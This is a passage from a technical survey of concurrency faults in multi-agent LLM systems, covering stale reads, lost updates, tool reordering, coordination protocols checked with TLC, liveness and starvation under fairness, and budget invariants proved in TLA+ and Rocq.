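Khan arranges four of the faults into five levels. L0 rules out none of them, and each later level rules out one more: stale generation at L1, causal cascades at L2, tool-effect reordering at L3, and phantom tools at L4. The faults could be ordered in 24 ways, and he chose this order for practical reasons, so real systems need not fit it. By his informal assessment, SagaLLM, a planning system that undoes earlier steps when a later one fails, prevents causal cascades but not stale generation, a combination that matches none of the five levels.

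### What Khan proves and what he measures

The Verus proofs show that Khan's detectors are sound and complete, meaning they report a fault exactly when its condition holds. But the condition for causal cascades is broader than the fault itself, so that detector can raise false alarms. To conclude from a report that fresh data would have changed the agent's output, one must also assume that the output is deterministic.

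Khan also wrote three runtimes and used them with live agents. The first uses locks. The second, serializable snapshot isolation, checks at commit that everything the agent read is still current. The third, default snapshot isolation, makes the same check but skips it when an operation writes nothing. Khan proves that the first two prevent stale generation, and that the third does too if every operation writes something. He does not prove that any of them prevents the other faults.

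In 3 of 100 test sessions under default snapshot isolation, an agent read a support ticket and passed its conclusion to the next agent without writing to the shared memory. The ticket then changed. Because the first agent had written nothing, the runtime never checked whether the version it had read was out of date.

Even when an agent starts with a consistent snapshot, TLC finds a run in which another agent changes the values before the first agent commits. The check that the values are still current therefore has to happen at commit, after the language model has done its work.

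Separate programs implement the higher levels. The L2 runtime records which operations depend on which, and when it aborts an operation, it also aborts everything that relied on that operation. The L3 program releases effects in the order the agent issued them, however quickly each one finishes. The L4 program resolves each tool call against a saved copy of the tool list. Khan proves that each program prevents its fault. In 1,000 scripted scenarios, each did so every time, while an unguarded version failed every time.

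Of these higher-level programs, only the L2 runtime has run on sessions from real language models. In 120 of 600 sessions, a supervising agent withdrew a plan after another agent had acted on it. The unguarded version left a causal cascade in all 120, and the L2 runtime left none.

### Faults in released software

LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, keeps shared state in named fields, and by default a new write to a field replaces the old value. This default caused the lost update in ByteDance's deer-flow. Users could see a to-do list while the agent worked, but the list disappeared when the run ended because a later step sent an update with an empty to-do field. Khan reproduced the loss with two to-do items. Both survived once the field had a rule for merging new values with old ones.

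He also proves that, in a formal model of LangGraph's fields, a field that appends every update never loses one. The repair to deer-flow added a merge rule, but the rule clashed with another component that declared the same field with a different type. Removing the rule brought the original bug back, so the two components had to agree on how the field works.

The same kind of loss occurred in Letta, a system that gives agents long-term memory. Khan asked four agents to each add their next step to a shared plan, and ran this test six times. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared without an error message.

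LangGraph also has a component, ToolNode, that runs all the tool calls in a response at the same time. Khan tested it with five steps that have to happen in order: create a database, run migrations, load reference data, build a search index, and enable live traffic. In all 30 runs, GPT-4o mini requested several steps at once, and in 22 of them the steps took effect out of order. In some of these runs, the simulated system sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet.

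The language model had requested the steps in the right order, but ToolNode started them together, and the fastest finished first. Khan simulated the delays, so the figure of 22 out of 30 is not an estimate of how often this happens in deployed systems. When he gave every tool the same delay, the reordering stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and never triggered the fault, so whether the software behaved correctly depended on whether the language model requested several steps at once.

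A developer reading the transcript would not have noticed that the calls took effect out of order, because ToolNode lists results in the order of the requests. Across two language models, 33 responses contained several calls. The list looked correct in all of them, but in 24 the calls had taken effect out of order. When Khan ran the calls one after another instead, they took effect in order in all 33 responses.

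### How often stale reads matter

How often stale generation occurs depends mostly on how a system shares its state. Khan built six scenarios from public example templates and ran each 100 times. In five, the agents had no shared state to overwrite, and the fault never appeared. In the sixth, three agents read and wrote a common workspace, and the fault appeared in 90 of the 100 runs. Khan also found no stale generation in the 600 recorded runs that he could analyse from a public collection of 1,242, but few of those 600 had agents reading and writing the same data.

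A stale read may also have no effect on an agent's decision. Khan replaced the stale value with the current one and compared the agents' decisions. A reviewer, which assessed a shared document, changed its conclusion in all 43 cases. An engineer, which could also consult the original ticket, changed its conclusion in 18 of 33 cases. An editor, which wrote a definition from scratch, changed its conclusion in none of 100 cases.

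A check that refuses every stale commit therefore wastes some work. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this waste on sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role. Just before each operation took effect, they introduced a change that sometimes made it unsafe and sometimes was harmless. Checking the version number stopped every unsafe write but also blocked 80% of the operations after a harmless change. Checking the facts that made the operation safe also stopped every unsafe write, and it blocked no operations after a harmless change.

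The budget can use the second kind of check. The commit tests whether `cost[a] <= memory` instead of comparing versions, then subtracts the cost from the current amount. If A has spent 60 dollars, B can still spend 30 without calling its language model again for a new choice.

This only works if the check covers everything that matters. Zheng and colleagues also tried five dangers that they had left out of their safety conditions, and all five got past those conditions. The version check caught three but missed the two that involved a different table, such as a quota that ran out. In a separate test with a related record in another table, adding that table to the check was not enough because a new entry could arrive while the check was running, so both writers had to take the same lock.

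Agents can overspend a shared budget when each keeps its own record of spending. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a budget of $100,000 from which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Each has access only to its own part of the state, so both may spend. Neither overwrites the other's record, and a version check on each record would pass. Database engineers call this write skew. Sterling's solution is a central process that has access to the whole state and approves every change.

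Version numbers can also fail if they pass through the language model. Zheng and colleagues found that some language models miscopied the number they had been shown. If another writer then advanced the record to the miscopied number, the check passed and the unsafe write went through. This happened in 4.9% of decisions across three small language models, but it never happened when the orchestration layer kept the number.

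The information an agent receives after a refusal also affects whether it tries the unsafe action again. Agents did so in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown an old copy of the data, compared with 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and the current value.

### A canary release that copied a bad image

Lyu and colleagues recorded a fault of this kind on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs services across many machines. Each service starts from an image, a packaged copy of its program. A bad update had left three services on the wrong image, and agent A was assigned to find and repair them. Agent B was assigned to prepare a canary release of one of the three, `geo`. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of the traffic.

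1. A lists the services and finds three with the wrong image. The canary does not exist yet.
2. At 4.5 seconds, B reads the image that `geo` is using, which is still the bad one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, B creates the canary with that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, A repairs `geo` and the other two services.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. No serial order produces this result. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found four bad services instead of three. Nothing looked wrong at the time, because the canary would not receive traffic until the next release.

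Some systems try to prevent conflicts by giving each agent different items to write. These two agents followed that rule, since A changed existing services and B created a new one, but they still conflicted because of what they read. Khan's stale-generation condition would catch this case only if the log treated the list of services as an item that A had read and B had changed.

Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger language model would have done no better, since every step was correct when the agent took it. That seems a little too strong, because A's final check listed the canary and A decided it was outside the incident. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image, though it would be unwise to depend on that.

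Another approach gives each agent a private copy of the state and merges the copies at the end. A live cluster cannot be copied and merged this way, but the approach can work well for code. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with separate workspaces scored 63.3%, against 55.5% for agents sharing one workspace and 57.2% for a single agent. But merging text does not catch every conflict. If one agent renames a function while another writes code that calls it by the old name, the files may merge cleanly and the program still fails.

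### Notifying agents instead of blocking them

CoAgent lets both agents continue and tells one of them when its information has changed. Before they start, the system fixes a serial order, for example A before B. Three rules then keep the run consistent with that order:

- An agent sees the writes of agents before it in the order, but not of those after it.
- Writes take effect immediately, and each tool first saves whatever it needs to undo them. If a write from an earlier agent arrives late, the system undoes the later agents' writes to that item, applies the late one, and then puts the others back. It can skip this if a later write would have replaced the value anyway.
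- When an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides what to redo.

For actions that nobody can undo, an agent has to wait until every agent before it has finished.

Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones. Lyu and colleagues show why with an example in which one agent sets *x* to half of *y* and another sets *y* to half of *x*. If each were notified of the other's changes, both would recalculate forever. With a fixed order, the first sets *x* once, and the second recalculates *y* once and stops.

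An agent has to replace the old value and also revise any plans or decisions it based on that value. Concord, described in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), deals with the outdated context but not with this revision, which CoAgent leaves to the language model. When A repaired `geo`, CoAgent notified B, which read the image again and corrected the canary with one command. This correction took 6.4 seconds and kept the rest of B's work.

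Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the result is serializable. The proof assumes, among other things, that the language model correctly judges which parts of its work a notification affects, but the model misjudged this in 5 of 100 trials.

The researchers ran ten trials of each of ten pairs of tasks, five from office work and five from cluster repair. They designed every pair to conflict. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive language model.

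| Method | Result on the ten pairs | Speed compared with serial | Tokens compared with serial | Canary case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | The standard for correctness | 1× | 1× | 50.2 s, correct |
| No coordination | 13% of trials correct | About 1.5× | About 1× | 31.8 s, wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 1.04× | Substantially higher | 53.1 s, correct |
| Optimistic control | 0.95 aborts per trial | 0.93× | 1.83× | 63.7 s, correct |
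| CoAgent | Within 5% of serial correctness | 1.4× | 1.15× | 32.8 s, correct |

In the canary case, both agents took shared locks on nearly everything at the start, and each then needed to write something the other had locked. The system broke the deadlock by cancelling B, which had to start again. Under optimistic control, B finished its work but failed the final check and lost about 32 seconds of work.

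### Why the cost estimates differ

Khan's figures suggest that the classical methods add much less overhead. Snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens than an unguarded run in one workload, and he could not detect a difference in most of the others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a workload where three agents handled a support ticket in turn, but it added almost none in the other two workloads. Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, found that locking and optimistic control eliminated nearly all the benefit of running agents concurrently.

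Part of the difference is in what they measured. Khan's main comparison counts tokens and their price, and an agent waiting for a lock uses no tokens. Locking can therefore remove all the speed gained from concurrency without adding to the token cost. His data contain signs of this. In the support-ticket workload, locking doubled the median time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 10.5 to 21.4 seconds. In a test with up to sixteen agents competing for the same data, locking left token use unchanged, but he calculated that it would make the work take several times as long.

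The workloads also differed in how often agents conflicted. One of Khan's three had almost no conflicts, while every pair in the CoAgent trials was designed to conflict. When Khan varied the amount of conflict, the extra tokens used by snapshot isolation rose in proportion to the share of commits that failed, from about 11% when one in ten failed to about 97% when nine in ten did. The 97% is close to the 83% that Lyu and colleagues measured for optimistic control, so the two papers' results largely agree for heavily contested data.

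A failed commit also wasted less computation in Khan's tests. His runtimes reject a single operation, usually one response from the language model, whereas the CoAgent trials restarted the agent's whole task. In his workload with an editor and a reviewer, each session used little computation, but both guards discarded the reviewer's change every time, so it never reached the shared document. The CoAgent trials counted a run as correct only if both tasks ended as they would have in some serial order, so an agent had to redo whatever it lost.

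## Deadlock, starvation and whether work finishes

In Khan's workload with an editor and a reviewer, the guarded system broke no safety property, yet the reviewer's change never got through. Ruling out this kind of failure requires a liveness property, which TLA+ builds from the "always" operator `[]`.

The formula `<>F`, read "eventually F", means that F is true now or at some later time. It is shorthand for `~[]~F`, "F is not false forever". Three combinations cover most uses:

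- `[]<>F` means that F is true infinitely often. However long the system has run, F will be true again.
- `<>[]F` means that from some moment on, F stays true.
- `F ~> G`, read "F leads to G", abbreviates `[](F => <>G)`. Whenever F is true, G is true then or later.

In the budget module, `phase[a] = "commit" ~> phase[a] = "read"` means that an agent ready to commit eventually gets an answer, which may be a refusal. `Spec` alone does not guarantee even this, because it allows every agent to stop at any time.

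### Weak and strong fairness

A step is *enabled* when the current state permits it. Fairness assumptions require that a step which is enabled often enough eventually happens. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Liveness*, part of a library of machine-checked proofs, defines two kinds, which look like this in TLA+:

```
WF_v(A) == <>[](ENABLED <<A>>_v) => []<><<A>>_v
SF_v(A) == []<>(ENABLED <<A>>_v) => []<><<A>>_v
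```

`<<A>>_v` is an `A` step that changes `v`, so a stuttering step doesn't count. Under weak fairness (`WF`), a step that stays enabled from some moment on happens infinitely often. Under strong fairness (`SF`), a step happens infinitely often if it is enabled infinitely often, even if it is repeatedly disabled in between.

The choice between weak and strong fairness matters for locks, because an agent can take a lock only while it is free. If another agent keeps releasing the lock and taking it back, the waiting agent's step is enabled repeatedly but never continuously. Weak fairness then allows the agent to wait forever, whereas strong fairness guarantees that it eventually gets the lock.

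An engineer can also assume fairness for some steps and not others. Wayne notes in an essay on fairness that a specification can allow a workflow never to start but require it to finish once it has started. This suits an agent that may reasonably decide it has nothing to buy.

### Three ways to get stuck

| Fault | What happens | Can the repaired budget do this under weak fairness? |
|---|---|---|
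| Deadlock | No agent can take a step | No |
| Livelock | Agents keep taking steps, but none gets anything done | No |
| Starvation | Some agents get work done while another never does | Yes |

Freedom from deadlock in this sense is a safety property, because a finite run can reach the stuck state. TLC checks for it by default, but reports only states in which no part of the system can take a step. If two agents wait for each other while a third keeps working, the check passes. In the literature on locks, "deadlock freedom" often means something stronger, the liveness property that if some processes are waiting for a lock, one of them eventually acquires it. This property also rules out livelock.

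Deadlock is common when agents claim shared resources at the same moment. In *DPBench* (2026), groups of five agents that could not communicate deadlocked at rates from 25% to 90%, depending on the language model. A standard remedy is to make every agent take its locks in the same fixed order.

The budget module has no locks, and every phase has a step that the agent can take, so it cannot deadlock. The other two entries in the table need an argument. Let weak fairness apply to each agent's steps, and let `Succeed(a)` be a commit that passes the version check:

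```
Step(a)    == Read(a) \/ Generate(a) \/ Commit(a)
FairSpec   == Spec /\ \A a \in Agents : WF_vars(Step(a))
Succeed(a) == Commit(a) /\ seenVer[a] = version

Progress     == []<><<\E a \in Agents : Succeed(a)>>_vars
NoStarvation == \A a \in Agents : []<><<Succeed(a)>>_vars
```

`Progress` holds. Suppose successful commits stopped at some point. The version number would then stay fixed, since only a successful commit changes it. Weak fairness ensures that every agent keeps taking steps, so some agent would finish its current attempt, read the fixed version number, pick a cost and try to commit. The version it had read would still be current, so the commit would succeed, which contradicts the assumption.

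`NoStarvation` fails. The following six steps can repeat forever:

| Step | `version` afterwards |
|---|---|
| B reads | 7 |
| A reads | 7 |
| A's language model picks 0 | 7 |
| A commits successfully | 8 |
| B's language model picks 50 | 8 |
| B tries to commit and is refused | 8 |

Both agents keep taking steps, so this behaviour satisfies weak fairness, but B never spends anything.

Strong fairness for `Commit(B)` does not help, because `Commit(B)` already happens infinitely often and fails each time. Strong fairness for `Succeed(B)` does not help in the run above either. That step is enabled only when B is ready to commit and its version is still current, but A always commits while B's language model is working, so B's version is out of date before B is ready. `Succeed(B)` is therefore never enabled, and the fairness assumption has no effect. It would help only if B repeatedly became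 ready with a current version and A then committed just before it. Since generating text takes far longer than committing, most of B's failures would instead be caused by commits A made while B's model was still working.

A can choose to spend 0, so the loop can run forever without using up the money. If commits that spend nothing left the version number unchanged, at most 100 commits could raise the version number, and B would eventually succeed, though perhaps with nothing left to spend. A shared document has no such limit, because agents can edit it indefinitely.

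TLC can find the starvation, even though no finite run refutes a liveness property. In a formal model with finitely many states, an infinite run must revisit a state, so TLC can print a counterexample as a finite run that ends in a loop. The version number makes the state space infinite because it never stops rising, and a constraint such as `version <= 4` would cut off the infinite runs in which an agent starves. Replacing the numbers with one flag per agent makes the state space finite and keeps those runs. An agent's read sets its own flag to true, and any successful commit sets every flag to false, so the flag holds the same information as `seenVer[a] = version`.

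### Preventing starvation

If refusals were random, B would eventually get through, but it could take many attempts. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes software that sits between agents and their shared data and refuses commits based on outdated reads. In a test with deliberately heavy competition, run on S-Bus and two ordinary databases, 427,308 of 472,750 attempted commits met a conflict and none corrupted the data. At that refusal rate of about 90%, if attempts were independent, an agent would have about a 40% chance of succeeding within five attempts and would need 46 attempts for a 99% chance.

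Real attempts are not independent, though. If one agent takes a minute per attempt and another commits every ten seconds, the slower agent may fail every time. Preventing starvation therefore requires changing the design.

One way to prevent starvation is a queue. An agent joins the queue before it reads, and only the agent at the front may read, choose and commit. With five agents, each waits for at most four others. A lock with strong fairness also prevents starvation, but it doesn't limit how many times others may go first. According to *On the Notions of Bounded Bypass* (2026), a limit on overtaking implies freedom from starvation, which implies freedom from deadlock in the stronger sense, but neither implication holds in reverse.

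Both designs lose the benefit of running agents concurrently. A compromise lets agents work freely at first and reserves a turn for any agent that has been refused, say, three times. While the reservation lasts, the orchestration layer holds back other agents' commits.

### When the language model does not reply

`FairSpec` assumes that every call to the language model eventually returns a usable cost, because `Generate(a)` stays enabled until it happens and weak fairness requires that it eventually does. In practice, this assumption can fail if a connection hangs or a provider has an outage.

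If agents take turns using a lock or a queue, one that hangs during its turn stops all the others, whereas with version numbers the others continue to commit. Cursor saw some agents fail while holding locks and others try to take locks they already held. Its engineers replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, which they found simpler and more robust.

A timeout removes the assumption that every call returns:

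```
Timeout(a) == /\ phase[a] = "generate"
              /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![a] = "read"]
              /\ UNCHANGED <<memory, version, spent, seen, seenVer, cost>>
```

With this added to `Step(a)` and `Next`, weak fairness requires only that the agent either gets a reply or times out. The orchestration layer can ensure that with a clock, but it must also discard late replies. Otherwise an agent that has lost its turn could still write after the next agent has started.

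The timeout also invalidates the proof of `Progress`, because every call might time out and the agents would then read and retry forever, which is livelock. Strong fairness for `Generate(a)` repairs the proof, since each new attempt enables the step again. It assumes that a language model called over and over will sometimes answer in time. This is weaker than assuming that the model answers every call, but it is still an assumption about the provider.

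An engineer can also guarantee that the agents stop by limiting the number of attempts. For example, `left[a]` can start at 20 and fall by one at each read, with no read allowed at zero. Every step, including a timeout, then lowers the number `3 * left[a] + r`, where `r` is 2 while the language model is working, 1 when the agent is ready to commit, and 0 otherwise. This number starts at 60 and cannot go below zero, so the agent takes at most 60 steps. Weak fairness ensures that it keeps taking them until it has no attempts left.

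Most termination proofs rely on a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. Liu's theorem about step caps assumes that each call returns, so it is more useful once a timeout makes that true. If calls time out after 60 seconds, 20 attempts take at most 20 minutes, plus the time for reading and committing.

This proof shows only that an agent terminates, which it also does after being refused 20 times. Even an agent whose commit succeeds may have bought the wrong thing, because the formal model doesn't include what the user wanted.

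### TraceFix

In TraceFix, an agent drafts coordination protocols and repairs them with TLC. To test how much these methods help when language models carry out the protocols, Xia and colleagues wrote 48 tasks in 16 settings, such as a software build, a drug laboratory and a survey paper with several authors. Each task involves three to seven agents. The descriptions list the participants, shared resources and message channels, but not the order in which agents should take locks or exchange messages.

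For each protocol, Claude Opus 4.6 first listed the agents, the locks and counters, and the channels with the messages allowed on each. It then wrote each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+. Where an agent makes a decision, such as approving a draft or asking for changes, PlusCal's `either ... or` makes TLC explore both outcomes.

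TLC checked that no two agents hold the same lock, that the agents never deadlock, and that no locks or unread messages remain at the end. When a check failed, the language model received the counterexample and edited the steps. Thirty of the 48 protocols passed on the first attempt, and the others needed one to four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 hard tasks passed on the first attempt. TLC checked each finished protocol in less than a minute, and the largest had 7.7 million states.

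Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. All nine tasks that used locks but no messages passed the first time, because the language model made every agent take locks in alphabetical order. The errors came from messages combined with retries. In the hardest version of the survey-paper task, a data analyst handled one request from each researcher and then finished. A reviewer asked one researcher for changes, so that researcher sent the analyst a new request, which nobody would ever read. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. TLC's counterexample had 97 steps. In the repaired version, the analyst keeps running until every researcher has reported being done.

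Some repairs simplified the protocol's branching or retries so that TLC could finish before running out of time, not to correct an error. This can remove behaviour that the task needs, in which case TLC verifies an easier protocol than the one intended.

Xia and colleagues then ran the tasks with simulated tools, using two smaller language models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano. They tried four ways of coordinating the agents, with zero, one or two injected faults and three repetitions each, for 3,456 runs in total. The results for gpt-5-mini were:

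| Coordination | Objectives met, average | Runs meeting every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompts, with a monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the prompts, no protocol monitor | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator performs all lock and message operations | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Agents coordinate in a shared chat | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

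The reduction in deadlock and livelock from 31.1% to 14.1% comes from a separate experiment that compared protocols that had passed TLC with versions that had failed. It covered 15 of the tasks in 270 runs, all with the monitor. This is the better evidence for model checking, because only the protocol differed. Average completion also rose, from 72.6% to 82.1%, and the gap was widest when the researchers injected faults.

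A deadlock that TLC finds may still be rare in practice. One unrepaired protocol let a developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and let the program that runs the builds hold the server while waiting for the repository. None of its nine runs deadlocked. With two injected faults, however, it met 70.8% of its objectives, compared with 100% for the repaired version.

### Why verified protocols still stall

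TLC verified each protocol as a sequence of steps, but the monitor checks only that an agent uses a lock or channel that exists and sends a permitted message. The order of the steps appears only in the prompt. An agent that takes two permitted locks in the wrong order therefore passes the monitor and can bring back the deadlock that TLC had eliminated. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to steps taken out of order. They propose that the monitor track each agent's place in the protocol and reject steps that come too early.

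The mediator's results suggest that stricter enforcement has a drawback. It had the fewest deadlocks, but fewer than half its runs met every objective, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A protocol could include recovery steps for such failures, but only if someone anticipated them. More capable language models may follow the order more reliably. Switching from gpt-5-mini to the weaker gpt-5-nano lowered average completion by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated systems, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two.

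TLC also did not check liveness, so a protocol could pass and still permit livelock or starvation. Xia and colleagues left liveness out because some valid protocols need not end. For example, a reviewer may reject drafts indefinitely. That is a good reason not to require termination unconditionally, but an engineer could instead assume strong fairness for the reviewer's approval and check that the work then finishes. TLC would accept the endless rejections but still report an agent that waits for a message nobody will send.

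### What a monitor can detect

A runtime monitor checks a system while it runs, so it can check only the steps taken so far. This is enough to catch a violation of a safety property, because the violation happens at a particular step. For example, a budget monitor can add up the payments and block any payment that would take the total above 100 dollars.

A monitor cannot refute a liveness property, because B's next commit might succeed even after a thousand refusals. It can confirm that B has committed once, but not that B will keep committing forever. TLC can do more because it works from the whole formal model and can show that nothing forces the system out of a loop.

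The practical solution is to monitor a deadline. "B commits within 20 minutes" is a safety property, since 20 minutes without a commit refutes it. If the deadline is too short, a slow agent that was about to succeed will trigger a false alarm.

Monitoring several agents raises another difficulty, because information takes time to travel between them. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, presents a language for conditions that one agent can evaluate using only what it has learned so far. In his example, a committer decides whether to merge a change to some code after a test runner has examined it. Part of the condition is:

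```
@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)
```

`@TestRunner` refers to the latest event at the test runner that the committer could know about, directly or through other agents' messages. `S` means "since". The condition is true if the tests have passed and the status has not been "failed" or "pending" since then. A separate condition checks that the result is for the version proposed for merging, and the security scan has similar conditions.

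To evaluate such conditions, each agent counts the events it knows about at every other agent, stores the latest results from each, and attaches both to every message it sends. The receiver compares the counts and copies whatever is newer. The "since" part needs no stored history, because it is true now if the tests have just passed, or if it was true one event earlier and the status is still acceptable. Bollig proved in Lean that the monitor's output always matches the condition's definition. The proof covers the algorithm but not the Python program that implements it. For the merge example, the monitor added less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and 1.2 kilobytes per message, which is negligible next to a call to a language model.

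The answer can be correct and still lead to a bad merge. If a later test fails but the message reporting it is still in transit when the committer decides, the condition is true, because the latest result the committer could know about is a pass. The merge goes ahead, although a central log ordered by sending time would list the failure before it. No monitor that relies on delivered messages can prevent this kind of stale read. To avoid it, the committer would have to ask the test runner for confirmation and wait for a reply.

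Causal Past Logic has operators for "previous" and "since" but none for "eventually", so it cannot express the requirement that a good change is eventually merged. If the test runner crashes before reporting, the merge condition stays false and the change stays unmerged, even though each evaluation of the condition is correct. The workflow needs its own rule for that case, such as asking a human reviewer after ten minutes.

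## Proofs that hold for any number of agents: inductive invariants and Rocq

TLC found no error in the repaired budget, but it checked only two agents and a few commits. Each larger number of agents needs its own search, and a long run may contain a fault that no shorter run has.

Suppose the data store keeps the version number in three bits, so it returns to 0 after 7. B reads 100 dollars at version 0 and starts its language model. Meanwhile, A makes eight commits totaling 60 dollars. The version is now 0 again, so B's commit of 50 dollars passes the check, and the agents have spent 110 dollars. TLC would miss this under the constraint `version <= 4`.

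Induction covers every size and every length at once. It needs a condition `Inv` on a single state, and proofs of three formulas:

```
Init => Inv
Inv /\ [Next]_vars => Inv'
Inv => WithinBudget
```

`Inv'` is `Inv` with every variable primed, so it describes the state after the step. The first formula means that `Inv` holds at the start. The second means that no step can make it false, so it holds after any number of steps. The third means that the property we want holds whenever `Inv` does. A condition that satisfies the first two formulas is an inductive invariant.

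The second formula concerns a single step, so proving it doesn't require exploring whole runs. But it must hold for steps from every state that satisfies `Inv`, including states the system can never reach.

### Strengthening the budget invariant

A natural first attempt for the repaired budget is

```
memory + spent = Limit  /\  memory >= 0
```

This property implies that `spent` is at most `Limit`, and every reachable state satisfies it. But it is not inductive, because it also allows unreachable states from which one step can violate it. The table gives three such states, each with the clause that excludes it. In all three, B is ready to commit and the limit is 100.

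| State | Step | Result | Missing clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 40, spent 60, version 1. B has recorded amount 100 and version 1, and picked 50. | B commits | 110 spent | If an agent's version is current, its recorded amount is current too |
| Memory 100, spent 0, version 0. A has recorded 100 and version 0, and picked 60. B has recorded 100 and version 1, and picked 50. | A commits | B's version is now current, but its amount is not | An agent's version is at most the current one |
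| Memory 100, spent 0, version 0. B has recorded 100 and version 0, and picked 150. | B commits | Memory −50 | A chosen cost lies between 0 and the recorded amount |

Adding the three clauses gives the full invariant:

```
Inv ==
  /\ memory + spent = Limit
  /\ memory >= 0
  /\ \A a \in Agents :
       /\ phase[a] # "read" =>
            /\ seenVer[a] <= version
            /\ (seenVer[a] = version => seen[a] = memory)
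       /\ phase[a] = "commit" => cost[a] \in 0..seen[a]
```

A machine-checked version also needs a line for each variable giving the kind of value it holds. The rest of the proof goes through the actions one by one.

At the start, memory holds the full limit, nothing is spent, and no agent is in mid-operation, so the clauses about agents hold trivially.

`Read(a)` changes neither the memory nor the total. It records the current amount and version, which is what the clauses require of agent `a`.

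`Generate(a)` changes only the agent's phase and cost, and it picks the cost from `0..seen[a]`.

The proof for a successful `Commit(a)` uses all the clauses. The agent's version is current, so `seen[a]` equals `memory`. The step therefore subtracts the cost from `memory` and adds it to `spent`, which leaves the total unchanged. The cost is at most `seen[a]`, so the new amount is not negative. Any other agent `b` in mid-operation had a version no higher than the old one, so its version is strictly below the new one. The clause about equal versions then doesn't apply to `b`, so it doesn't matter that `b`'s recorded amount is out of date.

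A refused commit changes only the phase of agent `a`, and so does a timeout. A stuttering step changes nothing.

The argument involves only the agent that moves and one arbitrary other agent. It doesn't depend on the size of `Agents`, so it holds for any number of them. The only fact it uses about the language model is the range of the cost. The argument fails for the three-bit counter because a successful commit must produce a version above every recorded one, and the counter doesn't do this when it wraps around.

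The alternative repair, which tests `cost[a] <= memory` at the commit and subtracts from the current amount, has a much shorter proof. With this repair, the first attempt at an invariant is already inductive because the commit doesn't rely on anything the agent recorded earlier.

Finding the extra clauses is usually the hard part. A model checker can help if the engineer uses the proposed invariant in place of `Init` and checks whether one step can break it. *TLAPS-Bench* teaches its AI agents this technique. Its worked example is Raft, a protocol that keeps identical logs on several servers by electing a leader for each numbered term. The property to prove is that no term has two leaders. The accepted proof strengthens this by adding that every leader has votes from a quorum and that each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two quorums share a server, and that server can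 vote for only one candidate in a term, so two candidates cannot both become leader.

### The same theorem in Rocq

In Rocq, the budget could look like this. The fragment leaves out the proofs of the two lemmas and the definition of `step`, which has one case for each action.

```
Inductive phase :=
| Idle
| Thinking (seen ver : nat)
| Ready (seen ver cost : nat).

Record state := St {
  memory : nat;  version : nat;  spent : nat;
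  agent : nat -> phase }.

Inductive reachable (limit : nat) : state -> Prop :=
| start : reachable limit (St limit 0 0 (fun _ => Idle))
| next : forall s t,
    reachable limit s -> step s t -> reachable limit t.

Definition ok (m v : nat) (p : phase) :=
  match p with
  | Idle => True
  | Thinking seen ver => ver <= v /\ (ver = v -> seen = m)
  | Ready seen ver cost =>
      ver <= v /\ (ver = v -> seen = m) /\ cost <= seen
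  end.

Definition inv (limit : nat) (s : state) :=
  memory s + spent s = limit /\
  forall a, ok (memory s) (version s) (agent s a).

Lemma inv_start : forall limit,
  inv limit (St limit 0 0 (fun _ => Idle)).
Lemma inv_step : forall limit s t,
  inv limit s -> step s t -> inv limit t.

Theorem within_budget : forall limit s,
  reachable limit s -> spent s <= limit.
Proof.
  intros limit s H.
  assert (I : inv limit s).
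  { induction H.
    - apply inv_start.
    - eapply inv_step; eassumption. }
  destruct I as [total _].
  lia.
Qed.
```

`nat` is the type of natural numbers. The agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and any of them may stay idle forever, so the theorem covers every finite number of agents. The clause `memory >= 0` is unnecessary because a `nat` cannot be negative. But subtraction on `nat` stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Without `cost <= seen`, an agent could spend 150 dollars and leave 0 in memory, and the proof would fail at the total rather than at `memory >= 0`.

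Rocq treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as a program of that type, called a proof term. The proof term of `within_budget` is a function that takes a limit, a state and a proof that the state is reachable, and returns a proof that the amount spent is within the limit. Because the function works for every input, a finite text can cover infinitely many cases.

Few people write proof terms by hand. Instead, they write tactics between `Proof` and `Qed`, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. `induction H` splits the proof into the starting state and one further step, and `lia` solves linear arithmetic problems. At `Qed`, the kernel checks the finished term against the theorem. A faulty tactic may therefore fail to find a proof, but the kernel would reject any wrong term the tactic produced.

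A proof can also rest on axioms, which are statements the user declares true without proof. If someone ended `inv_step` with `Admitted` instead of a proof, Rocq would still accept `within_budget`. The command `Print Assumptions within_budget` would then list `inv_step`, because it displays the assumptions on which a theorem relies, according to Rocq Prover's *Vernacular commands*. For a complete proof of this example, the list would be empty.

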